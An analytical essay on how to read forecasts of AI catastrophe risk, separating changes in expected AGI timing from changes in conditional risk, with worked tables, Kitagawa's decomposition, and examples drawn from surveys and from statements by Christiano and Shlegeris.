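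Some respondents may find it hard to ignore the events that would lead governments to act. Alexander's *Mantic Monday: The Monkey's Paw Curls* (2026) proposes a way around this. In his example, an oil strike has a 25% chance of happening and would both boost the economy, whoever governs, and help the Republicans win. Democratic policies produce three points more growth, but ordinary conditional markets show an advantage of only 1.4 points, because the Republicans win 90% of the time with oil and 50% of the time without it. He suggests asking people today to predict what those markets will show the day before the election. By then everyone will know whether oil was found, so the predicted gap is the full three points.

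The equivalent question for AI would be, "On the day before governments decide whether to pause, what do you expect your estimates of the risk to be with and without a pause?" Any accidents before that day would affect both estimates. The method fails if something still unknown to the forecaster on that day influences both the decision and the danger, for example if officials have seen secret test results.

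If the same people also answer questions about arrival periods, researchers can compare how each person's risk estimate changes with the arrival date to their answer about delay. Suppose someone's estimate is 20 points lower for arrival in 2035 than for arrival in 2030, but they think a five-year delay would lower the risk by only two points. Most of the difference between their two estimates then comes from what they would infer from the later date.

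## Why fixed-horizon estimates rise when arrival is expected sooner

Most public estimates of AI risk are fixed-horizon estimates, which cover a set period such as "by 2040" or "within the next decade". Someone may raise such an estimate only because they now expect AGI sooner, but many readers conclude that the person now thinks AI is more dangerous.

If nothing except AGI can cause the catastrophe, an estimate for 2040 is the product of two probabilities:

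P(C by 2040) = P(AGI by 2040) × P(C by 2040 | AGI by 2040)

A forecaster who comes to think AGI is twice as likely to arrive by 2040 can double their estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe by that year without changing their mind about how dangerous AGI would be.

### One curve with two timelines

Lifland's answers to the 2022 poll make a good example because they give both a chance of arrival and a risk for each period. The table combines Lifland's risks with two timelines, Lifland's own from 2022 and an invented one for someone who expects AGI much sooner.

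| AGI arrives | Risk, in both cases | 2022 timeline | Contribution | Shorter timeline | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65% | 0% | 0% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 60% | 8% | 4.8% | 40% | 24% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 55% | 28% | 15.4% | 35% | 19.25% |
| All arrivals before 2040 | | 37% | 20.85% | 75% | 43.25% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 15% | 7.5% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 17.1% | 10% | 4.5% |
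| All dates | | 100% | 50.45% | 100% | 55.25% |

The forecast for 2040 rises from about 21% to about 43%, although the risk for each arrival period is the same in both cases. Nearly all of the increase comes from the chance that AGI arrives before 2040, which rises from 37% to 75%. The average risk if AGI arrives before 2040 also rises, from 56% to 58%, because more of those arrivals fall in the late 2020s, where Lifland's curve is higher.

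Over all dates, the risk rises only from about 50% to 55%. With the 2022 timeline, nearly 30 percentage points of risk come from arrivals after 2040, which a forecast for 2040 leaves out. With the shorter timeline, only 12 points come from arrivals after 2040. Most of the apparent increase in the 2040 forecast is risk that the forecaster already expected, but at a later date.

These figures assume that any catastrophe comes in the same period as AGI, so if AGI arrives in 2038 and causes one, it does so before 2040. Lifland's question had no closing date, so the 55% for the 2030s could include a catastrophe in 2070. If catastrophes instead come five years after AGI on average, and arrivals are spread evenly through each period, the two estimates for 2040 fall to about 14% and 33%. The second is now well over twice the first, because most early arrivals in the 2022 timeline are in the 2030s,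 when a delay of a few years often pushes the catastrophe past 2040.

We also can't tell from the doubling whether the forecaster thinks early arrival is more dangerous. The next table repeats the calculation for a flat curve at 50% and for Lifland's curve in reverse, which rises from 45% for the earliest period to 65% for the latest. Here we again assume that catastrophe follows in the same period as arrival.

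| Curve | By 2040, 2022 timeline | By 2040, shorter timeline | All dates, 2022 timeline | All dates, shorter timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (Lifland's) | 21% | 43% | 50% | 55% |
| Flat | 18.5% | 37.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Rising (Lifland's reversed) | 20% | 39% | 60% | 55% |

All three forecasters would report that their risk estimate for 2040 had roughly doubled, but only the one with the falling curve would have become more pessimistic about the eventual outcome.

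### Splitting a change into two parts

Real forecasters often revise their timelines and their views of the danger together. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to separate two such changes. Her problem was that one population can have a higher death rate than another because its people are older, or because people of the same age die more often. Arrival periods can take the place of her age groups:

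change in estimate = Σ (wᵢ′ − wᵢ) × (rᵢ + rᵢ′)/2 + Σ (rᵢ′ − rᵢ) × (wᵢ + wᵢ′)/2

Here wᵢ is the old probability that AGI arrives in period i, and rᵢ is the old risk of catastrophe by the chosen year if AGI arrives then. A prime (′) marks a new value. The first sum is the change due to timing, and the second is the change due to risk. For a forecast about 2040, periods after 2040 have a risk of zero, so they add nothing to either sum.

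Leo, an imaginary forecaster, starts with Lifland's curve and 2022 timeline. He then adopts the shorter timeline and also decides that AGI is ten percentage points more dangerous in every period. His estimate for 2040 rises 29.9 points, from 20.85% to 50.75%.

| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival | Risk | Points due to timing | Points due to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1%, then 0% | 65%, then 75% | −0.7 | 0.05 |
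| 2025 to 2030 | 8%, then 40% | 60%, then 70% | 20.8 | 2.4 |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28%, then 35% | 55%, then 65% | 4.2 | 3.15 |
| Total | | | 24.3 | 5.6 |

About four fifths of the rise comes from timing, even though Leo really has become more worried about AGI itself.

The formula uses averages because the two changes reinforce each other. If Leo had changed his timeline first, his estimate would have risen by 22.4 points, and the higher risks would then have added 7.5. In the opposite order, the higher risks would have added only 3.7 points and the new timeline 26.2. Neither order is more correct, so Kitagawa's method averages the two results for each change.

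The two parts can also have opposite signs. Mona starts from the same place and adopts the same shorter timeline, but she also lowers the risk by 15 points in every period because of good news about safety research. Her estimate for 2040 still rises, from about 21% to 32%. Timing adds 19.55 points and the lower risks subtract 8.4. A newspaper could truthfully report that Mona's forecast of catastrophe by 2040 had risen by half, but readers couldn't tell from this that she had become more optimistic about AGI at every date.

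To use the method, a reader needs the forecaster's timeline and risk-by-date curve from both occasions. Very few people have published both even once.

### Time at risk

A fixed closing date also leaves less time at risk, the years between AGI's arrival and that date, if AGI arrives late. This lowers the risk for late arrival:

risk by the closing date = eventual risk × chance that the catastrophe, if it comes, comes before that date

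Suppose a forecaster puts the eventual risk of catastrophe at 20% no matter when AGI arrives, so the true curve is flat. The forecaster also thinks any catastrophe would come ten years after AGI on average. The simplest model of this delay is the exponential distribution, in which a catastrophe that has not happened yet always has the same chance of happening in the next year. If the average delay is L years, a catastrophe that will eventually happen has a 1 − e^(−t/L) chance of happening within t years of AGI.

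| AGI arrives | Years left before 2050 | Chance that a catastrophe, if it comes, comes by 2050 | Risk by 2050 | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20 | 86% | 17% | 20% |
| 2040 | 10 | 63% | 13% | 20% |
| 2045 | 5 | 39% | 8% | 20% |

If a survey asked only about catastrophe by 2050, this flat curve would appear to fall from 17% to 8% as the arrival date gets later. Extending the horizon to 2100 almost removes this apparent fall, because even an AGI arrival in 2045 then leaves 55 years for a catastrophe to occur.

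More time at risk can also raise a single person's forecast. If a forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive in 2045 and then becomes certain that it will arrive in 2030, the estimate for 2050 rises from 8% to 17%, even though the chance of AGI by 2050 stays at 100% and the eventual risk stays at 20%. The estimate also rises, from 8% to 18%, if the forecaster keeps the 2045 arrival date but decides that any catastrophe would come an average of two years after AGI instead of ten. News that AI would improve very quickly after AGI might well have this effect without making the forecaster more worried about the eventual outcome.

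Kitagawa's formula can count a change in timing as a change in risk. If a forecaster moves the likely arrival date from 2038 to 2031, the chance of arrival in the 2030s may stay the same, but the estimated risk of catastrophe by 2040 if AI arrives in that decade goes up, because more time is left before 2040. Grouping arrival dates into shorter periods reduces this error. Asking forecasters separately for the eventual risk and the delay between arrival and catastrophe is better still.

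How much this matters depends on how long forecasters expect catastrophe to take after arrival, and they seem to differ widely. In the 2026 expert panel's rapid-progress scenario, the median risk was 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If AGI arrives in about 2030 in that scenario, an exponential delay would have to average several decades to fit both figures. With a delay that long, a question closing in 2050 would make a flat curve appear to fall more than threefold between arrival in 2030 and arrival in 2045. Christiano, by contrast, wrote in 2023 that nearly all of the takeover risk he expected would come within ten years of the first powerful AI. For someone who shares his view, a closing date in 2100 would hardly affect the shape of the curve, but one only a few years away could distort it badly.

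### Shlegeris's estimate for the next ten years

In 2026 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum asked Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research for the probability of human extinction in the next ten years. Shlegeris put the chance of AI taking over in that time at about 35%, and said takeover was the main reason to expect huge numbers of deaths within the decade.

Takeover is a different outcome from extinction. Shlegeris mostly agreed with Greenblatt's guesses that, after a takeover, about half the people alive would die on average and humanity would have a 25% chance of dying out within 300 years. Multiplying the 35% chance of a takeover in the next ten years by 25% gives about a 9% chance of a takeover in that period that leads to extinction within 300 years. The chance that extinction also happens within the ten years must be lower, and Greenblatt said extinction could take considerably longer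 than most of the deaths. Comparing the 35% with an older estimate of extinction risk would show a large rise, but only because the two estimates are for different outcomes.

The 35% also includes a judgement about timing, which Shlegeris did not give separately. If AI capable of taking over has a 50% chance of arriving within the ten years, the risk of a takeover in that time, given that it arrives, is 70%. If the chance of arrival is 90%, the risk is about 39%. The same 35% is therefore consistent with expecting a takeover in most cases where such AI arrives, or in a minority of them. Shlegeris did say that the AI Futures Project's model was fairly close to his own view of how long AI would take to get from weak AGI to superintelligence. This gives an idea of the delay he expected after AGI, but not of how likely he thought AGI was to arrive within the ten years.

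"The next ten years" also covers different years depending on when the forecast is made. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by 2028, 50% by 2036 and 60% by 2038, and thinks that 40% of arrivals would quickly lead to takeover. In 2026, the forecaster's ten-year estimate of takeover is 20%. If AGI has not arrived by 2028 and nothing else has changed, the chance that it arrives by 2038 is (60 − 5)/95, or 58%, and the new ten-year estimate is 23%. The estimate rises even though the only new information, that two years have passed without AGI, is slight evidence for later arrival.

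If Shlegeris gave a higher ten-year figure in 2028, the increase could reflect the passage of time rather than a change of mind about safety. To tell whether the conditional risk had risen, readers would need both figures to cover the same calendar years. They would also need the chance estimated on each occasion that AI capable of takeover arrives in each part of the decade, and some idea of how soon takeover would follow.

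### Christiano's warning about the next three years

*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano opened a series of public lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that one person could no more stop them than stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible, but hoped the real chance was lower because governments would slow development.

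In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published the following week, Patel (2026) asked about a shorter period. Christiano thought the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that slowed them much. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at roughly one in three if nobody slowed down.

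His estimates imply a takeover risk of more than 30% if superintelligence arrives within the year and developers don't slow down. The one-third chance of arrival is conditional on no slowdown, while the 10% takeover risk allows for one. He described the takeover risk without a slowdown only as significantly more than 10%. If he meant 15%, dividing by one third gives a risk of 45% if superintelligence arrives within the year, and if he meant 20%, it gives 60%. These figures cover only takeovers that happen before the year is over. Superintelligence that arrived in the eleventh month would have only a few weeks to take over, so his estimate of the eventual risk is presumably higher.

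The three-year figure is more useful because it sets a minimum. If takeover requires superintelligence, and the chance of takeover within three years at full speed is 50%, then the risk given that superintelligence arrives in those years is at least 50%. That risk would be 63% if superintelligence had an 80% chance of arriving within the three years, and 83% if it had a 60% chance. Christiano didn't estimate the chance of arrival within three years in these statements.

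It is harder to judge whether Christiano has become more worried about AI arriving at a given date. In Patel's earlier interview, also titled *Paul Christiano*, from 2023, he put the chance of AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure for collecting a star's energy, at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He warned that the numbers were months old and largely made up. In the same year he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with no end date. If the risk was the same for every arrival date, and he thought such AI was nearly certain to arrive eventually, these figures imply a 3% chance of takeover by 2030.

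A shorter timeline could explain only part of the difference between 3% and 50%. If the risk stayed constant at 22%, the estimate would rise only to 22% even if superintelligence were certain to arrive within three years. The most obvious explanation for the rest is a different assumption about what people do. The 22% allowed for everyone's efforts to prevent takeover, while the 50% assumes that development goes as fast as possible. In 2023 Christiano also estimated the risk if nobody made any effort to avoid takeover. He gave about a 50% chance that AI systems built by people would take over, and perhaps 80% to 90% that a takeover would happen eventually if the neglect continued.

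A company that races ahead can still do some safety work, so in 2023 Christiano would probably have put the risk from racing somewhere between 22% and 90%. Multiplying a 70% risk by a 70% chance of superintelligence within three years gives 49%, about a coin flip. Christiano could therefore have made his 2026 statement without changing his view of the danger at any arrival date. The published numbers are also compatible with his having become much more pessimistic, and he has advised people to treat his 2023 figures as having half a significant figure.

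To explain his estimate, he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Those results are mainly evidence about how soon very capable AI will arrive. But he also told Patel that the companies' security was too weak to prevent theft, and that their oversight was probably not mature enough to notice when things were going wrong. Both problems are reasons to expect more danger if superintelligence arrives soon, although he didn't say how much they had changed his estimate since 2023.

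To settle the question, Christiano would have to give the chance that superintelligence arrives within three years at full speed, the risk if it does, and how soon a takeover would follow. He would also have to say how he would have answered the same questions in 2023, with the same assumption about speed.

Second-hand accounts can make the comparison harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, wrote that pressing ahead as fast as possible brings a 50% chance of disaster. That summary keeps the assumption about speed but leaves out the three years, so it reads like an estimate of the eventual risk. The headline of Gibbs (2026), *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, comes from another remark in the lectures, about most of the people in the room. That remark covers the rest of their lives, and it would be true if an AI accident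 were more likely to kill them than any other single cause, even if the probability were well under 50%. A reader of these versions could easily think that Christiano had given several conflicting forecasts.

### When the horizon is a thousand years

If two people disagree about when AI will become dangerous, extending the forecast period should bring their risk estimates closer together. A Forecasting Research Institute project from April and May 2023 seems to show this, but the researchers changed the outcome being forecast as well as the end date.

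*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The researchers recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. After eight weeks of reading, debate and video calls, the median estimate was 20% among the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

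At a participant's suggestion, the researchers added a survey on outcomes up to 3023. It covered a wider set of disasters caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average human well-being below four on a ten-point scale.

| Outcome and period | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 208 |
| Any of the wider set before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 6.5 |
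| Any of the wider set, 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% | |
| Any of the wider set, 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% | |
| Any of the wider set by 3023 | 40% | 30% | 1.6 |

The gap in odds shrinks from about 200-fold in the first row to 1.6-fold in the last. Most of the reduction comes from widening the outcome, which narrows the gap to 6.5-fold in the second row, where the horizon is still 2100. Extending the horizon by about 900 years accounts for the rest.

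Measured in percentage points, the wider outcome increases the gap between the groups from 20 to 27, because the concerned group's estimate rises by more, and the longer horizon then reduces it to 10. Measured in odds, both steps narrow the gap. The sceptics' estimates for the three periods add up to about 40%, not 30%, because the figures are medians.

The near-agreement over a thousand years is therefore not agreement about extinction. When the survey asked separately about the period before 2100, the median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%. The sceptics were more worried about a large fall in well-being due to people misusing AI, at 4% against 2%. Without answers about extinction alone by 3023, nobody can say how much of the original gap a longer horizon would have closed. The survey after the 2022 tournament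 avoided this problem by extending the deadline for extinction from 2100 to 2200 without changing the outcome.

The longer-horizon estimates show that the two groups expect trouble at different times. The concerned group placed nearly all of its risk before 2100, while the sceptics placed most of theirs afterwards. One sceptic said their view of the risk would be substantially different if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

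The median concerned participant gave an 88% chance that, by 2100, AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median sceptic gave 90%. If "arrival" means AI of this kind, timing explains none of the two groups' disagreement about risk by 2100. The whole difference comes from what they expected such AI to do, with risk given arrival at about 23% for the concerned group and about 0.13% for the sceptics.

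Another question produced the opposite result. When asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". On this definition, the sceptics thought arrival before 2100 unlikely, so timing could explain much of the gap. Some sceptics argued that even very capable AI would leave a long tail of important tasks to people, or that robots would lag far behind. The median sceptic also gave a 20.4% chance that by 2100 powerful AI would exist but not be widely used, either because of its cost or because people decided against it, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

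Splitting a forecast into timing and risk therefore requires choosing a milestone, and that choice can determine whether a disagreement counts as one about timing or about risk. For example, the long wait for AI to gain real power is part of the risk if the milestone is AI that can do most mental work, but part of the timing if the milestone is AI that dominates the world.

### A test for a reported rise

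Before treating a higher estimate as evidence that someone thinks AI has become more dangerous, a reader can check four things.

1. Both estimates should be for the same outcome. Takeover, extinction and a fall in well-being can differ several-fold for the same person.
2. Both should end on the same calendar date. "The next three years" doesn't meet this requirement if the person spoke in different years.
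3. Both should make the same assumptions about what else happens, such as whether developers race or governments intervene.
4. The person should have given a chance of AGI arriving in each period on both occasions, using the same definition of AGI. The reader can then calculate how much of the rise comes from timing, including the extra time at risk.

A reader can't safely correct for a changed assumption by guessing its effect. The 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration re-estimated the risk by 2100, assuming that world economic growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070. Ten raised their estimates, eight lowered them and four made no change. Some thought such growth would be a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others thought it would show that people had learned to control it.

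The collaboration also produced a change that comes close to passing the test. Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the people, the outcome and the closing date stayed the same. The participants didn't give a full timeline at both the start and the end, but a change in expected timing is unlikely to explain the fall. Their estimated chance of powerful AI by 2100 would have had to fall by about a fifth, just after the release of GPT-4.

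Six of the 11 participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six wrote that governments and the public had responded to recent AI progress more strongly than expected. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. But one participant had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, so part of that person's decrease came from reclassifying the outcome and may not have reflected greater confidence that people would stay in control.

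## Why differences between forecasters do not show how one forecaster's risk changes

In a February 2026 survey, people who expected AGI sooner tended to give slightly higher estimates of catastrophe risk. This does not show that forecasters think late arrival is safer, because it compares different people, while a risk-by-date curve compares one person's answers for different arrival dates. Either comparison can show risk falling with later arrival while the other shows no change.

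### Three flat curves

Nadia, Omar and Petra are imaginary forecasters who each think the risk is the same whenever AGI arrives.

| Forecaster | Median year for AGI | Risk if it arrives before 2035 | Risk if it arrives from 2035 to 2045 | Risk if it arrives after 2045 | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 2033 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Omar | 2040 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Petra | 2047 | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

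The correlation between these forecasters' median years and their overall risks is −0.98, where −1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a falling line. The best-fitting line drops by about three percentage points a year. None of the forecasters thinks AGI would be any safer if it arrived ten years later, but someone who saw only the years and the overall risks might conclude that they think the delay would lower the risk by about 30 percentage points.

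Their timelines and their risk estimates could both come from some other belief. For example, Nadia may think intelligence is easy to build and hard to control, and Petra may think the opposite.

### Three steep curves

Quentin, Rosa and Stefan have the same median years as the first three, but each thinks the risk is more than two thirds lower for arrival after 2045 than for arrival before 2035. The table lists their figures for these two periods and for 2035 to 2045.

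| Forecaster | Median year for AGI | Chances of arrival | Risks if it arrives then | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quentin | 2033 | 60%, 30%, 10% | 40%, 20%, 10% | 31% |
| Rosa | 2040 | 20%, 60%, 20% | 60%, 30%, 15% | 33% |
| Stefan | 2047 | 10%, 30%, 60% | 70%, 40%, 20% | 31% |

Here the correlation between median year and overall risk is zero. Stefan expects AGI in the safer years, but he also gives it a higher risk than Quentin does for any given period of arrival, and the two differences cancel out. He might have a good reason for his higher estimates, because he would take arrival before 2035 as a sign of a sudden breakthrough that nobody had prepared for.

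A simple formula covers both examples. Suppose each person's curve is a straight line, and all the lines have the same slope, b. Let a be the risk a person gives for arrival in 2040, and m the average date at which that person expects AGI. Then:

slope across people = b + cov(a, m) / var(m)

The last term is the number of points by which a rises, on average, for each extra year that people expect to wait. For Nadia, Omar and Petra, b is zero, so the last term is the whole slope. For Quentin, Rosa and Stefan, whose curves are only roughly straight, the two terms cancel. A survey that asks each person for one date and one overall risk can estimate the left side of the formula, but it can't separate the two terms on the right.

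### The 2026 summit survey

The February 2026 survey went to attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in existential risk and AI safety. The organisers asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, and for the year by which AGI had a 50% chance of existing. They published results for the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing each job better and more cheaply than people. The definition includes physical work, and several respondents said they would have given earlier dates for desk jobs alone.

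The median risk was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. The median year for AGI was 2033. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and all fell between 2027 and 2045.

The correlation between expected AGI year and risk was −0.25, so differences in expected dates account for about 6% of the variance in risk estimates. The standard deviation of the risk estimates was 24.2 points, and predicting each person's estimate from their expected AGI year would still leave a typical error of about 23.4 points.

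With only 59 people, the correlation is also uncertain. The usual way to calculate a margin of error is to convert r to ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is −0.255 here, with a standard error of 1/√(59 − 3), or 0.134. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives an approximate 95% interval from −0.48 to 0.01. The data are therefore consistent with a moderate negative relationship and, barely, with no relationship.

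The organisers did not publish the standard deviation of the AGI years, but the quartiles and range suggest about four years. If so, estimated risk was about 1.5 percentage points lower for each year later that a person expected AGI. The typical curve in the 2022 forum poll fell at a similar rate, about 1.3 points a year from the late 2020s onwards. This similarity does not confirm that 1.5 points is how much one person's estimate falls per year, because people's expected dates may be related to how dangerous they think AGI would be at any given date. Flat curves like Nadia's could produce the same 1.5 points if people who expected AGI later thought it less dangerous at any given date, and much steeper curves could do so if those people thought it more dangerous.

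The question's wording probably added some noise. It didn't say that AI had to be the cause, and one respondent was thinking mainly of the effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another did not count the loss of human control as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still shaped the future. Such differences in interpretation would normally weaken a correlation.

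### Why the 2100 deadline probably matters little

A deadline can create a negative correlation by itself, because later arrival leaves less time at risk, but here the effect is probably small. AGI in 2031 would leave 69 years before 2100, and AGI in 2036 would leave 64. Even if catastrophe followed AGI by 50 years on average, 75% of catastrophes would come before 2100 in the first case and 72% in the second. With an eventual risk of 34%, the five-year delay would lower the estimate by about one point, compared with the seven or eight points that the correlation implies.

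The chance that AGI arrives after 2100, or never, could matter more. The survey asked only for the years by which people saw a 25% and a 50% chance of AGI, so it doesn't show how likely they thought very late dates were. If the people who expected AGI in 2036 put ten percentage points more probability on arrival after 2100 than those who expected it in 2031, that alone could lower their risk estimates by about three percentage points.

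Even people who expect AGI soon can have forecasts with such long tails. One commenter noted that the middle 80% of Kokotajlo's January 2026 forecast for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and argued that the survey understated uncertainty about timelines. Shlegeris replied that one person's uncertainty is a different kind of distribution from the spread of many people's medians. This distinction also applies to estimates of risk.

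### What choosing the attendees could do

Several commenters objected to treating the attendees as representative of experts. titotal pointed out that leaders in AI safety are likely to be unusually worried about AI and probably also expect AGI unusually soon, since people who think it is far away have less reason to enter the field. People who worry mainly about present-day harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend.

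Another commenter thought the invitations favoured one cluster of views, perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject, and that the organisers had given attendees memos promoting some of those views before polling them. An organiser accepted that the group was selected, but thought many people had answered before reading the memos. The memos promoted work on takeovers by people using AI, so they may have affected answers about priorities more than answers about dates. A third commenter named five other schools of thought, including academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI, and one attendee thought about half of them were decently represented.

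These objections are mostly about the averages, but selection can also raise or lower the correlation between expected dates and risk estimates. Suppose the two are unrelated in a community of 400 people.

| Group | People in the community | People who attend |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AGI soon, think the risk is high | 100 | 30 |
| Expect AGI soon, think the risk is low | 100 | 20 |
| Expect AGI late, think the risk is high | 100 | 20 |
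| Expect AGI late, think the risk is low | 100 | 2 |

Among those at the event, 60% of those who expect AGI soon think the risk is high, compared with 91% of those who expect it late. People who expect it late need some other reason to attend, and worry about AI is the obvious one. This selection makes the correlation between a later expected date and a higher risk estimate +0.31 among attendees. If the summit's attendees were selected in this way, the correlation among everyone interested in AI risk could be more negative than −0.25.

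A narrow range of dates also weakens a correlation. If the summit participants' expected dates had been spread three times as widely, and the relationship had otherwise stayed the same, the correlation would have been about −0.61.

Selection can instead create a negative correlation between date and risk by mixing groups that differ in both. Conjecture, an AI safety company, polled its staff in April 2023. Most of the 18 who gave a date for AGI chose 2030 or 2035, and the median estimate of the probability that losing control of AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 70%. A commenter found this unsurprising because the company's founder held similar views and organisations tend to attract people who agree with their leaders. AI researchers in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues expected that machines would be able to do every task by around 2047, and their median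 extinction risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. A survey that pooled the two groups would probably find a strong negative correlation, even if date and risk were unrelated within each group.

People who attend a public event on AI risk can differ greatly from researchers in how worried they are. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard that used a question adapted from the researchers' survey. Before the event, the audience's median answer was about 50%, compared with 5% for the researchers. The paper also attributes part of the gap to changes in wording and to two years of AI progress.

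### Evidence from AI researchers

Grace and colleagues asked thousands of researchers about both dates and risks. They did not report the correlation between the two, but they did compare groups. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines able to do every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. The Asian-educated group's median estimate of extinction risk was 10%, compared with 5% for those educated in North America or Europe. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, adds in its *FAQ* that Asian-educated researchers were less likely to respond, so a fully representative sample would probably have given earlier dates and higher risks.

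This pattern is weaker in the answers to a different question in the same survey. Respondents gave the probability that such machines would have an extremely bad long-run effect, such as human extinction, assuming the machines would exist at some point. The median was 5% for both the Asian-educated and the North American-educated groups. People often answer in round numbers, so the medians may hide a smaller difference, but the result depends on how the question is worded.

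Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers as a group came to expect the technology sooner without becoming more worried about where it would lead. The expected date moved from 2060 to 2047, while the median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

*Against a General Factor of Doom* (Heninger, 2022) gives one informal check for individual researchers. Using the 2022 survey, Heninger compared the chance that people gave to extinction from losing control of AI with the chance they gave to human-level machines within ten years. The two didn't look correlated, but Heninger gave no coefficient. Only 162 people answered that extinction question, and the survey randomly varied which version of the timing question they saw, so perhaps only 55 answered both. With so few people, a correlation as weak as the summit's would be easy to miss.

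Researchers could answer this question with the 2023 data, which Grace and colleagues have published in anonymised form. Everyone received the question about long-run effects, and about 1,700 people gave usable dates for machines able to do every task. The two ways of asking about dates produced very different answers, so an analyst should treat the two halves of the sample separately, but each half would still give the correlation between dates and expected effects to within about 0.07. The question about long-run effects has no deadline and assumes that the machines will exist, so neither the time at risk nor doubts about arrival should affect the result.

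Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found a strong link between "timelines" and views on how serious the risk is, but "timelines" meant the dates when respondents *wanted* AGI, not when they expected it. The survey also asked whether "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Experts who agreed tended to hold other sceptical beliefs, but this is partly because the statement itself combines distance with lack of worry.

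Even the groups' average answers rank differently on the two statements. On a five-point scale, safety researchers disagreed most that AGI was too far away (1.9) and that people overstate catastrophic risks (1.6). But academics agreed more than industry staff that AGI was too far away (3.2 against 2.9), while industry staff agreed more that the risks were overstated (3.6 against 3.3). Safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, and most came from a single fellowship programme.

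### A general sense of doom

Heninger looked for a "general factor of doom", a feeling about how badly things will go that determines people's answers to many separate questions. The idea came from a survey of climate experts. Those who expected the worst damage and had the least faith in current efforts were also the most opposed to geoengineering, though Heninger had expected them to be more open to it. If AI forecasters answer the same way, someone with a gloomy outlook might give both an early date and a high risk without having thought about how one affects the other.

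A shared belief could produce the same pattern through sound reasoning. In the LessWrong discussion of *Against a General Factor of Doom*, one commenter suggested that a person who thinks it is hard to align anything, whether AI, institutions or civilisations, would reasonably be pessimistic on several questions at once. Heninger proposes asking about many matters that have no obvious connection and checking whether the answers are still correlated. Either explanation could produce a correlation between risk and arrival dates across forecasters, even if each forecaster's own risk estimate stays the same whatever arrival date is assumed.

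### Data that would allow both comparisons

To study both relationships, researchers need the same people to estimate the chance of arrival in each period and the risk if arrival happens then. Of the 2022 poll's respondents, only Lifland published both sets of estimates, and the summit survey did not ask about the risk for any particular arrival period.

With both sets of answers, an analyst could measure how each person's odds of catastrophe change between periods, then compare those changes across the group. The analyst could also compare people's risks for the *same* arrival period, which removes the direct effect of their timelines. For arrival between 2035 and 2045, Quentin, Rosa and Stefan answer 20%, 30% and 40%. Those who expect AGI later are therefore more worried about any given date, which can't be seen from their overall risks because those are nearly equal.

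A survey that compares forecasters with one another would need about 120 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.25. A survey can need far fewer to show whether individual forecasters' risk estimates rise or fall with later arrival, because each person's answers are compared only with that person's other answers. In the 2022 poll, about 40 accounts were enough to show that nearly all respondents thought late arrival less dangerous.
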